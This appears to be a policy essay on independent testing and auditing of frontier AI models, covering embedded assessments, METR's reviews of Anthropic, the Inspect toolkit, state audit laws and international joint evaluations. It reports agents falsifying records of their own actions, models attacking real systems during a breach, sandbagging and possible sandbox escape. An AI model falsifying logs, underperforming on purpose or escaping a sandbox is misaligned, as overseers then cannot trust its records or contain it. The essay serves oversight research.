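Embedded assessments are meant to combine a developer's access with an outsider's independence. Charnock and colleagues define them as assessments in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. Regulators already inspect banks, nuclear plants and meat producers on site.

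Evaluators need to directly test a developer's internal systems, such as its sandboxes, training environments and the software that monitors its AI agents. They also need to talk to staff, who often know about unwritten practices, and to read documents such as incident reports and earlier test results. With all three kinds of access, they can check what people tell them against what they see. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the developer should explain any refusal.

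METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An ordinary outside test would almost certainly have missed it, because the fault was in the company's systems rather than in the model. Embedded evaluators can also examine models that a company builds only for internal use, which a test triggered by a public launch would not cover.

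The second assessment showed how much even an on-site evaluator can miss. After the Hugging Face breach, METR worked at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models that may be misaligned. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and 1.2 million message board entries, using AI analysis that cost roughly $400,000. But they couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify records of their own actions, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the evaluators reviewed.

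Both assessments were short, and their findings may date quickly because companies keep changing their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Because evaluators may learn trade secrets, they suggest company-managed laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The legal and reputational risks of volunteering are harder to address, because a company can avoid them by refusing to take part.

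### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR then took on the broader question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI models help build better AI models, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best example so far of what deep access can produce and of its limits.

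According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

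METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main measurement is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

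Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, but has to rely on METR's judgment of what the missing evidence implies.

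Three weeks before the report came out, Anthropic announced narrower redaction rights over METR's work, but the broader right still applied to the report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian news report (2026) describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

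These terms look clearly better for the public than a right to redact anything non-public. They would be a bigger improvement if they also covered evidence like the material missing from the November report, but it's not clear that they do. Anthropic could still argue that information about how it speeds up its research falls into a protected category.

### Can developers mark their own work?

The obvious objection to testing by developers is that they are assessing their own systems. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. Even an honest company can go wrong when it writes the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides what to publish, because it can give itself the benefit of the doubt at each step.

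One reply is that a company can acceptably evaluate its own models if it publishes its methods and someone else checks its work. The Frontier Model Forum gives outsiders roughly this role, saying they can help confirm that a company's internal methods effectively measure the relevant abilities and risks, and that the findings are robust.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that this can work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall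 risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Anthropic gave METR more access after this unfavourable review.

A later review found a problem that published material alone would not have revealed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said it had plausibly exceeded that factor overall. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

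These reviews happened because Anthropic allowed them, and developers have promised very little outside review. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, on whether outsiders would replicate the company's evaluations of its models' abilities. OpenAI was second at 25%, and both companies left outside involvement to their own discretion. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or help design its testing methods. All twelve scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

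The scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and they are somewhat out of date. The review closed before Anthropic replaced its May 2025 policy in February 2026, and Anthropic's October terms with METR go well beyond the commitments in the review. But those terms cover only one evaluator at one company. With a framework, the public would at least know what to expect from a company before the company has bad news to report.

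The reply also fails if a developer sets out to deceive its reviewers. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet technically feasible. Publishing the methods in full doesn't solve this, since a developer could use the details of a held-out test to game it.

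Outside review is weakest at companies that don't want it, which is where it is most needed. The best-documented reviews are of Anthropic, which invited them, and a careless or dishonest developer can decline. Publishing results is also voluntary in many cases. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Outsiders could see that the card was missing, but not what xAI's tests had found.

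## The case for common tools and rules with many testers

Independent evaluators spend a lot of time on problems that other evaluators have already solved. Adan and colleagues cite surveys of the field that found auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections. Supporters of the third position want to provide these in common and leave the testing to many organisations.

The argument is partly economic. Many organizations can share good testing software or a standard contract at almost no extra cost. Skilled testers, however, can only work in one place at a time, and a central body that employed them all would lose the variety that comes from separate teams. Supporters would therefore centralize the software, the methods, the approval of testers and perhaps the decision about who tests whom. Several leading testers already use common software, but the common rules are mostly proposals,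 voluntary guidance and laws that have yet to take effect.

### How Inspect works

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, in May 2024. It is open source, so anyone can read, use and change the code. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions and right answers, "solvers" that get an answer out of the model, and a scorer that marks the answer.

UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation illustrates this with the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The right answer is the pantry, because she moved it there herself, but it would be the bucket if the question were about Noah.

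- The dataset is a table with two columns. One contains the story and the question, and the other contains the right answer, "pantry".
- The example uses three solvers in a row. One prompts the model to reason step by step, the next collects its answer, and the last has the model criticise that answer and improve it.
- The scorer is a language model that compares the final answer with "pantry". A simple text comparison might fail because the tested model could answer in a long sentence.

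The tester starts all this with one command that names the test and the model, and can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name. Inspect also saves a log, so a colleague can later go through the individual questions and answers.

A hacking test needs a sandbox because the model issues commands for a computer to carry out, whereas in the Sally-Anne test it only writes text. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three add-ons for building the sandbox. Docker Compose sets up a handful of linked containers, which are lightweight isolated environments. Kubernetes manages larger and more complex set-ups. Proxmox provides full virtual machines, whose stronger isolation suits high-risk tests.

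The toolkit comes with guidance on how much isolation a test needs. It covers which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and which outside networks the model can reach. A tester can be strict about one of these and relaxed about another. UK AISI, for example, left internet access on in its July 2026 range test.

### What testers can already borrow

UK AISI also hosts Inspect Evals, a shared collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. Allaire explains in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, so they duplicated work and didn't review one another's versions. The collection launched in 2024 with dozens of tests, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It now has more than 200, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Over the same period, the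 number of contributors to Inspect itself grew from over 50 to over 240.

Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built an open-source platform on top of Inspect and contributes to its code. UK AISI has also helped METR, Apollo and the American centre adopt the sandboxing tools.

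UK AISI published these figures to promote its own software, and a count of tests doesn't measure their quality. Apollo's switch is better evidence, because Apollo chose to give up a system that already worked.

The Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI released in June 2026, covers the rest of what a testing organisation has to build. It has five layers:

- Evaluate is the framework for writing and running tests.
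- Isolate covers sandboxes and how to match them to the risk of the work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use. It lets an organisation control its spending and keep records for audits.
- Run is the platform researchers work on, with its machines, data and computing power.
- Scale lets a team run the largest open-weight models on supercomputer-scale hardware.

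A researcher can take one component of the playbook, or an organisation can use all five layers as a plan for what UK AISI calls "building their own AISI". This should help small teams most, since they are least able to start from scratch. But a university can't get classified knowledge or deeper access to closed models from the playbook, so supporters of this position also want common rules.

### Common methods and conditions

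In July 2026, the international network of government institutes, now called NAAIMES, finished its first joint guidance, which covers automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). AISI hopes the guidance will make different evaluators' results easier to compare. The following month, NIST published a draft method that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Two organisations could therefore follow the NIST method correctly and end up with quite different tests.

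Other rules concern the terms on which evaluators work. One is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign of growing agreement on the conditions evaluators need, and as a source on developers' habit of giving evaluators very little time. A shared standard could help with this because evaluators have little bargaining power on their own. A developer can replace one small evaluator that insists on an extra week, but if all the good evaluators insist on it, the developer has to agree or go without them. AEF-1 can have this effect only if most evaluators follow it.

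Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract should cover access, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluator. The security terms can reduce the evaluator's independence. A developer may reasonably want to log what evaluators do on its systems, but too much control over their notes and records could make the assessment less credible.

### Levels of assurance

When a company announces that it has passed an outside audit, readers need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for this purpose, each specifying roughly how long an audit lasts and what the auditor can see.

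| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, plus a little internal information | Yes; companies have run early pilots |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, safety documents, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
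| 3, high | Several years | White-box access, and authority to look into any area of concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance | No |

At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described. The auditor would also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

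Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still be misleading about the company's risks. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use, or it may loosen a filter the week after the audit. It may also protect its model weights badly even though its public service is well protected, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

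Kalkar and colleagues think a finding should apply much more narrowly, to one version of one AI service in one kind of use, not to a developer or a family of models. For example, a company might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening might need an independent evaluation.

The right scope for an audit probably depends on the harm. A hiring tool does harm when an employer uses it, so the evaluator has to examine that use. A model that can break into computer networks may do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, so an audit of its uses alone would come too late. Disagreement over scope will make common rules harder to write, because auditing a model and auditing its use require different skills and access.

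### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring an independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York don't require such an audit.

The audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as contributing, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. Each company must also hire an outside auditor every year.

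The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The company must give the auditor everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

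The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could usefully check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but the company chooses those tests and sets its own danger thresholds. A company could therefore get a good report by following a weak framework. The auditor's access to documents looks closer to level 2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, but the Act doesn't require the testing that even level 1 involves.

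It's also unclear who will do the work. The auditor must have relevant experience and no financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it doesn't specify who sets such standards for AI safety or who approves auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, say that the profession the law describes doesn't exist.

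California has done roughly the reverse of Illinois, which will have compulsory audits but no accredited auditors. SB 813, which California's legislature passed in September 2026, sets up a system for certifying independent verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't require any developer to use a certified verifier.

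A federal law could combine common rules with many testers. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Developers can comply with the Illinois law by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict and that the state has approved for this purpose.

### Who chooses the auditor

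In Illinois, the developer will choose its auditor and pay the bill. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking that choice away. A federal clearinghouse would do three jobs:

1. It would accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards.
2. It would collect fees from developers that opted in, and use the money to support the auditors.
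3. It would assign an auditor to each audit.

An auditor would then have less reason to please the company it audits, because the company couldn't decide whether to rehire it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes separating funding from the choice of assessor, with companies paying into a common fund.

The federation has also published plans for a stronger national centre, but this memo explains why the government might do better to supervise testers than to run the tests itself. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so a government tester would be more exposed to partisan pressure. The clearinghouse could face the same pressure, because the government would oversee it directly. Still, a politician who wanted to suppress a bad result would probably find it harder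 to influence a dozen private auditors than a single government laboratory.

The bigger weakness is that developers could stay out, as they can with voluntary reviews today. The clearinghouse would work much better alongside a law like the one in Illinois, if that law accepted only auditors the clearinghouse had assigned.

The US government tried a simpler arrangement in February 2025, when it made Scale AI, a company that mainly provides training data for AI models, the first outside evaluator authorized to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and Scale would develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer a model and choose to share the results with institutes around the world, so that one round of testing might satisfy several governments.

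Scale AI argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. It compared the tests to college readiness exams. The subjects it listed were mathematics, reasoning and coding rather than weapons or deception, and a developer could keep a bad result from the government. The partnership has since moved closer to safety testing with DualChem. But a single approved company that also sells training data has a potential conflict of interest when it tests its own customers' models. Accrediting several firms and assigning them neutrally would reduce that risk.

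Developers are about to choose auditors without such a system in place. The six companies that signed the White House's September accord agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

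| Scheme | Who approves testers? | Who picks the tester? | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI arrangement, 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute, starting with one company | The developer, by volunteering to use Scale | No, and sharing results is optional |
| White House accord | No approval system in the published deadlines | Apparently the developer | No; it is a voluntary pledge |
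| California SB 813 | A state agency | Presumably the developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | Yes, from 2028, if it is large enough |
| Clearinghouse proposal | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | No; developers opt in |

### Common software doesn't make a common test

Two teams could run the Sally-Anne questions on Inspect and get different scores for the same model. One might use all three solvers from the example, while the other asks each question once. They might also use different grader models, one more lenient than the other. On a hacking test, they might set different computing budgets, which made a large difference in UK AISI's experiments. Saying only that a test was run on Inspect therefore gives readers very little idea of what the testers did.

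Supporters can reply that common software makes such differences much easier to find and remove. One team can send another the short script that defines its test, and the second team can run exactly the same test. If the scores still differ, the two teams can compare logs question by question. Teams with incompatible software would first have to rebuild each other's tests, which might introduce new differences.

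This reply seems right, but it only helps if testers share their scripts and logs, which they won't always be able to do. The logs of a weapons test, for example, may contain the information the testers are trying to protect. Testers also need to agree on settings as well as software if they want to compare models, though different settings may be an advantage when they are looking for unknown problems.

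### One flaw can reach every tester

When many testers depend on the same code, they can all make the same mistake. If a shared scorer wrongly marked some dangerous answers as harmless, every team using it would underestimate the danger. Their results would agree, so the mistake would look like a confirmed finding. UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research all build on Inspect, so agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than if each had its own software.

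Common tools also create a security risk, because if a model found a way out of a widely used sandbox, the same method might work at several organisations. The Hugging Face breach showed that models can attack real systems during a test. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and controls the test, so a model that attacked it from inside could do much more than one that only damaged its sandbox. UK AISI says it may face this risk in the future and is considering how to prevent it.

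Supporters can reply that a fix also reaches everyone, and that hundreds of contributors are more likely to notice a flaw than one small team. Separate software can also lead to mistakes that a well-tested shared set-up might prevent, such as Irregular's misconfigured sandbox in the summer of 2026. For most small teams, shared software is probably safer than anything they could build themselves. But it would be sensible for at least one major tester to keep using independent software for the highest-stakes tests, so that it could catch a flaw the others had all inherited.

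### Accreditation can become a formality

Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but worry that "momentum is outpacing design". Governments are creating verifiers before anyone has settled what they should check, and the industry could shape that decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A company might use an accredited auditor's certificate to deflect criticism, even if the audit was shallow.

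Developers also prefer to keep control over outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says the Forum's members use such assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own teams' work. If accreditors let the industry define what is appropriate, accreditation would change very little.

Brundage and colleagues share the worry about box-ticking. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Charnock and colleagues add that rotating evaluators can keep them from growing too close to a company.

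Some auditors also want rules for commercial reasons. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the White House accord, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The writer would benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound because a thorough audit costs more than a quick one, and a company that only wants a certificate will buy the quick one unless something stops it.

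These safeguards would do more to ensure auditors' independence than their competence. An accreditor can check fairly easily whether an auditor owns shares in a developer, but it's much harder to check whether the auditor would catch a dangerous model. Building tests that measure what they should remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A crash-test laboratory can prove its skill by running a settled procedure correctly, but AI safety has few settled procedures. Accreditors could instead give applicants a model with a hidden problem that the accreditor already knows about, such as Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, and accredit only those who find it.

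## Do different testers get the same result?

People can compare models tested by different organisations only if those organisations would give the same model roughly the same score. Otherwise, a gap between two companies' results might come from the testers rather than the models. Such disagreement between testers would be one of the best arguments for a national centre, but that argument would be much weaker if testers already agree or could easily reach agreement.

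The most direct evidence comes from three joint exercises that the international network of government institutes now called NAAIMES ran in late 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes wanted to study testing methods rather than judge particular models. The models are now old, but most of the problems the institutes found aren't specific to them.

### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. One test was GSM8K, a public set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*,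 the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

The teams then shared their code and logs and went through the model's answers together. They found problems with output parsing, where software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and with the token limit, which can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. Singapore had first recorded the model as getting about 10% of the problems wrong. Its corrected score was 96.2%, an error rate of about 4%, so more than half of the apparent mistakes came from the test set-up.

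This example supports arguments for both centralized and federated testing. Three expert teams using nearly the same method got scores more than six points apart on a school maths test, which suggests that scores from testers who never talk to each other are hard to compare. But the teams found the problem because they had three scores to compare. If Singapore had been the only tester, 89.9% would have looked reasonable. A single centre would repeat its mistakes consistently, but its comparisons could still be unfair, because a short token limit lowers the score of a long-winded model more than that of a concise one.

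The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about passages of text. Some questions have no answer in the passage, which tests whether a model makes things up. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. They scored the answers with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives).

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
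|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time tuning its prompts for this test, and its score was more than nine points above the British one. The teams had measured the model with different amounts of help, very little in the British test and a lot in the American one, so there was no mistake to debug. The American approach seems more useful for testing dangerous abilities, since an attacker can also spend time on prompts.

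The International Network of AI Safety Institutes discussed two remedies. Testers can agree on their methods before they start, or they can report the range of scores they get from different prompts. A range is less convenient than a single number, but it would have shown readers that the same model could get both the British and American scores.

### Budgets, attempts and tools

Hacking tests give testers more choices, because the model works through many steps with software tools. In July 2025, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, which they called Model E and Model F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 tasks, which were much easier for both models. The three institutes started with the same settings: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands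 and Python code. Each institute then changed some settings, one at a time.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that most of these changes made surprisingly little difference. Neither adding instructions about reasoning nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only Model E, which did worse at high temperatures. Model F may have been unaffected because other settings already limited its randomness. The choice of benchmark mattered more than anything else the institutes varied.

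The result for prompts looks inconsistent with the pilot, probably because the American team in the pilot tuned its prompt to one test, while the institutes in this exercise only added general advice about how to think.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million also had almost no effect. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but even with the higher limit, it mostly used the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution. Model F tended to give up early. On both benchmarks, the models' performance had largely leveled off before 1 million tokens.

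In UK AISI's 2026 experiments on simulated networks, by contrast, results showed no sign of levelling off even at 100 million tokens. The tasks were different, but newer models can probably also make better use of a long attempt. A token budget that is generous for one generation of models could therefore be far too small for the next.

This problem affects common rules as well as a national centre. If every tester used the same 2.5-million-token limit, their scores would be easier to compare, but the testers might all badly underestimate the newest models. It would be safer to test each model at several token limits and publish the score at each, so that readers could see whether the score was still rising at the highest limit.

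Testers also have to decide how many attempts to give the model. On Intercode, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so for 39. A tester who tries each task only once will therefore get a partly random score. In the exercise, this uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts, but ten attempts were not much better than five.

How testers count attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its average score on that task is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. Two testers could run identical tests and report either number. The higher one is relevant for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, because they need only one success.

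### When another model does the marking

A capture-the-flag task has a simple answer key, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Testers often give this job to another language model, known as a judge, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the judge is unreliable, two testers with different judges can get different scores from the same answers.

The February 2025 exercise tested this in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A judge model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable,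 and people who knew the language marked the answers too.

The judge and the human raters disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The human raters found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. That 11.4-point gap is smaller than the disagreement rate in Japanese or Telugu, so a judge whose mistakes favoured one model could have ranked the two in the wrong order.

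The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. It also made some stranger mistakes. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model said that it couldn't reveal the password but that the password wasn't "Delta012", and the judge decided the secret was safe. The judge also objected to a story in Farsi about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but it accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb.

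Human testers can disagree too, sometimes for good reasons. The Canadian institute marked the Cantonese answers and found that a question about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test of misuse, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A tester in a country with a longer copyright term could reasonably mark the same answer differently. A national centre would avoid this disagreement by applying one country's law, but its scores might be misleading elsewhere.

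AI agents were even harder to mark than chatbots. In the other half of the July 2025 exercise, the same nine participants studied whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two judge models marked everything the agents did. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of risk.

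Sometimes the judges misunderstood the task. In one case, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and both judges classed the request as harmless. Judges and people also differed over agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The people failed these agents for having done part of the task, but some judges passed them.

The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders, so testers can't correct the scores by lowering them all by the same amount. They need to check each judge in each language, which takes people who know that language well. This is a fairly strong argument for involving many countries, since a single centre would struggle to hire such people for every language that matters.

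The human marks weren't a perfect standard either. Seah and colleagues found that some annotators readily marked a case as impossible to assess, while others still chose pass or fail. The annotators also had to decide whether an agent acts unsafely when it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Translation also caused failures unrelated to safety. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, the tool would fail.

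Each agent did only one run of 156 tasks in each language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The exercise is good evidence that automated marking of agents was unreliable in 2025, but not of small differences between languages. Newer automated judges may well do better.

### Who ran the models

The joint exercises provide less evidence about whether testers agree than you would expect from their name, because many participants never ran a model. Adan and colleagues give the most careful account of who did what.

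Design authority, as distinct from infrastructure authority, can be divided into two levels. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the answers. An institute with only content authority contributes tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Kenya had only content authority in July 2025, when it contributed ten fraud tasks.

The study has 29 records, one for each of the ten member institutes in each of the three exercises, minus the United States in the third, which it did not join. Each record covers the institute's part in the design, whether it ran models, and whether it had direct access to them or worked on another institute's results. Institutes ran models in 13 of the 29 records. The lead institutes did so in every exercise, while no runs by Kenya or Canada are documented.

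| Exercise | Lead institutes, all of which ran models | Others that ran models | Documented supporting roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | None named | None named |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Australia | Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea |
| Hacking, February 2025 | UK | None recorded | Australia, EU, France, Japan, South Korea, US |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore | France, South Korea | Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya |
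| Hacking, July 2025 | UK | Australia, EU | Canada, Kenya, South Korea |

The hacking half of the February exercise, for example, involved seven institutes. France contributed a benchmark of its own, and Japan and South Korea translated benchmarks. But UK AISI is the only institute on record as having run the tests, so this half couldn't show whether two testers would get the same result. In practice, it was closer to centralized testing with international advice.

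The division of work may also have affected the scoring. Kenya, the network's only African member, worked on Kiswahili, one of the languages in which the judges were least reliable. The network also tested Telugu and Hindi, although it had no Indian member. Adan and colleagues note that the institutes best placed to notice scoring errors in these languages had the least control over the scoring tools. They don't claim this caused the errors, and a shortage of training data in these languages could explain them just as well.

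The published documents do not make clear whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, and they may be incomplete. Reports tend to describe the lead institutes' work more fully, so other members may have done work that nobody recorded. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the roles of the other seven members are unknown. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which should help settle this.

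### Which government tests first

Two testers can compare results only if both have access to the model. The joint exercises largely avoided this problem by using models with public weights. For an unreleased closed model, the developer decides who gets access, and in September 2026 the White House tried to influence that decision.

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's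 report to Bloomberg the next day.

The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

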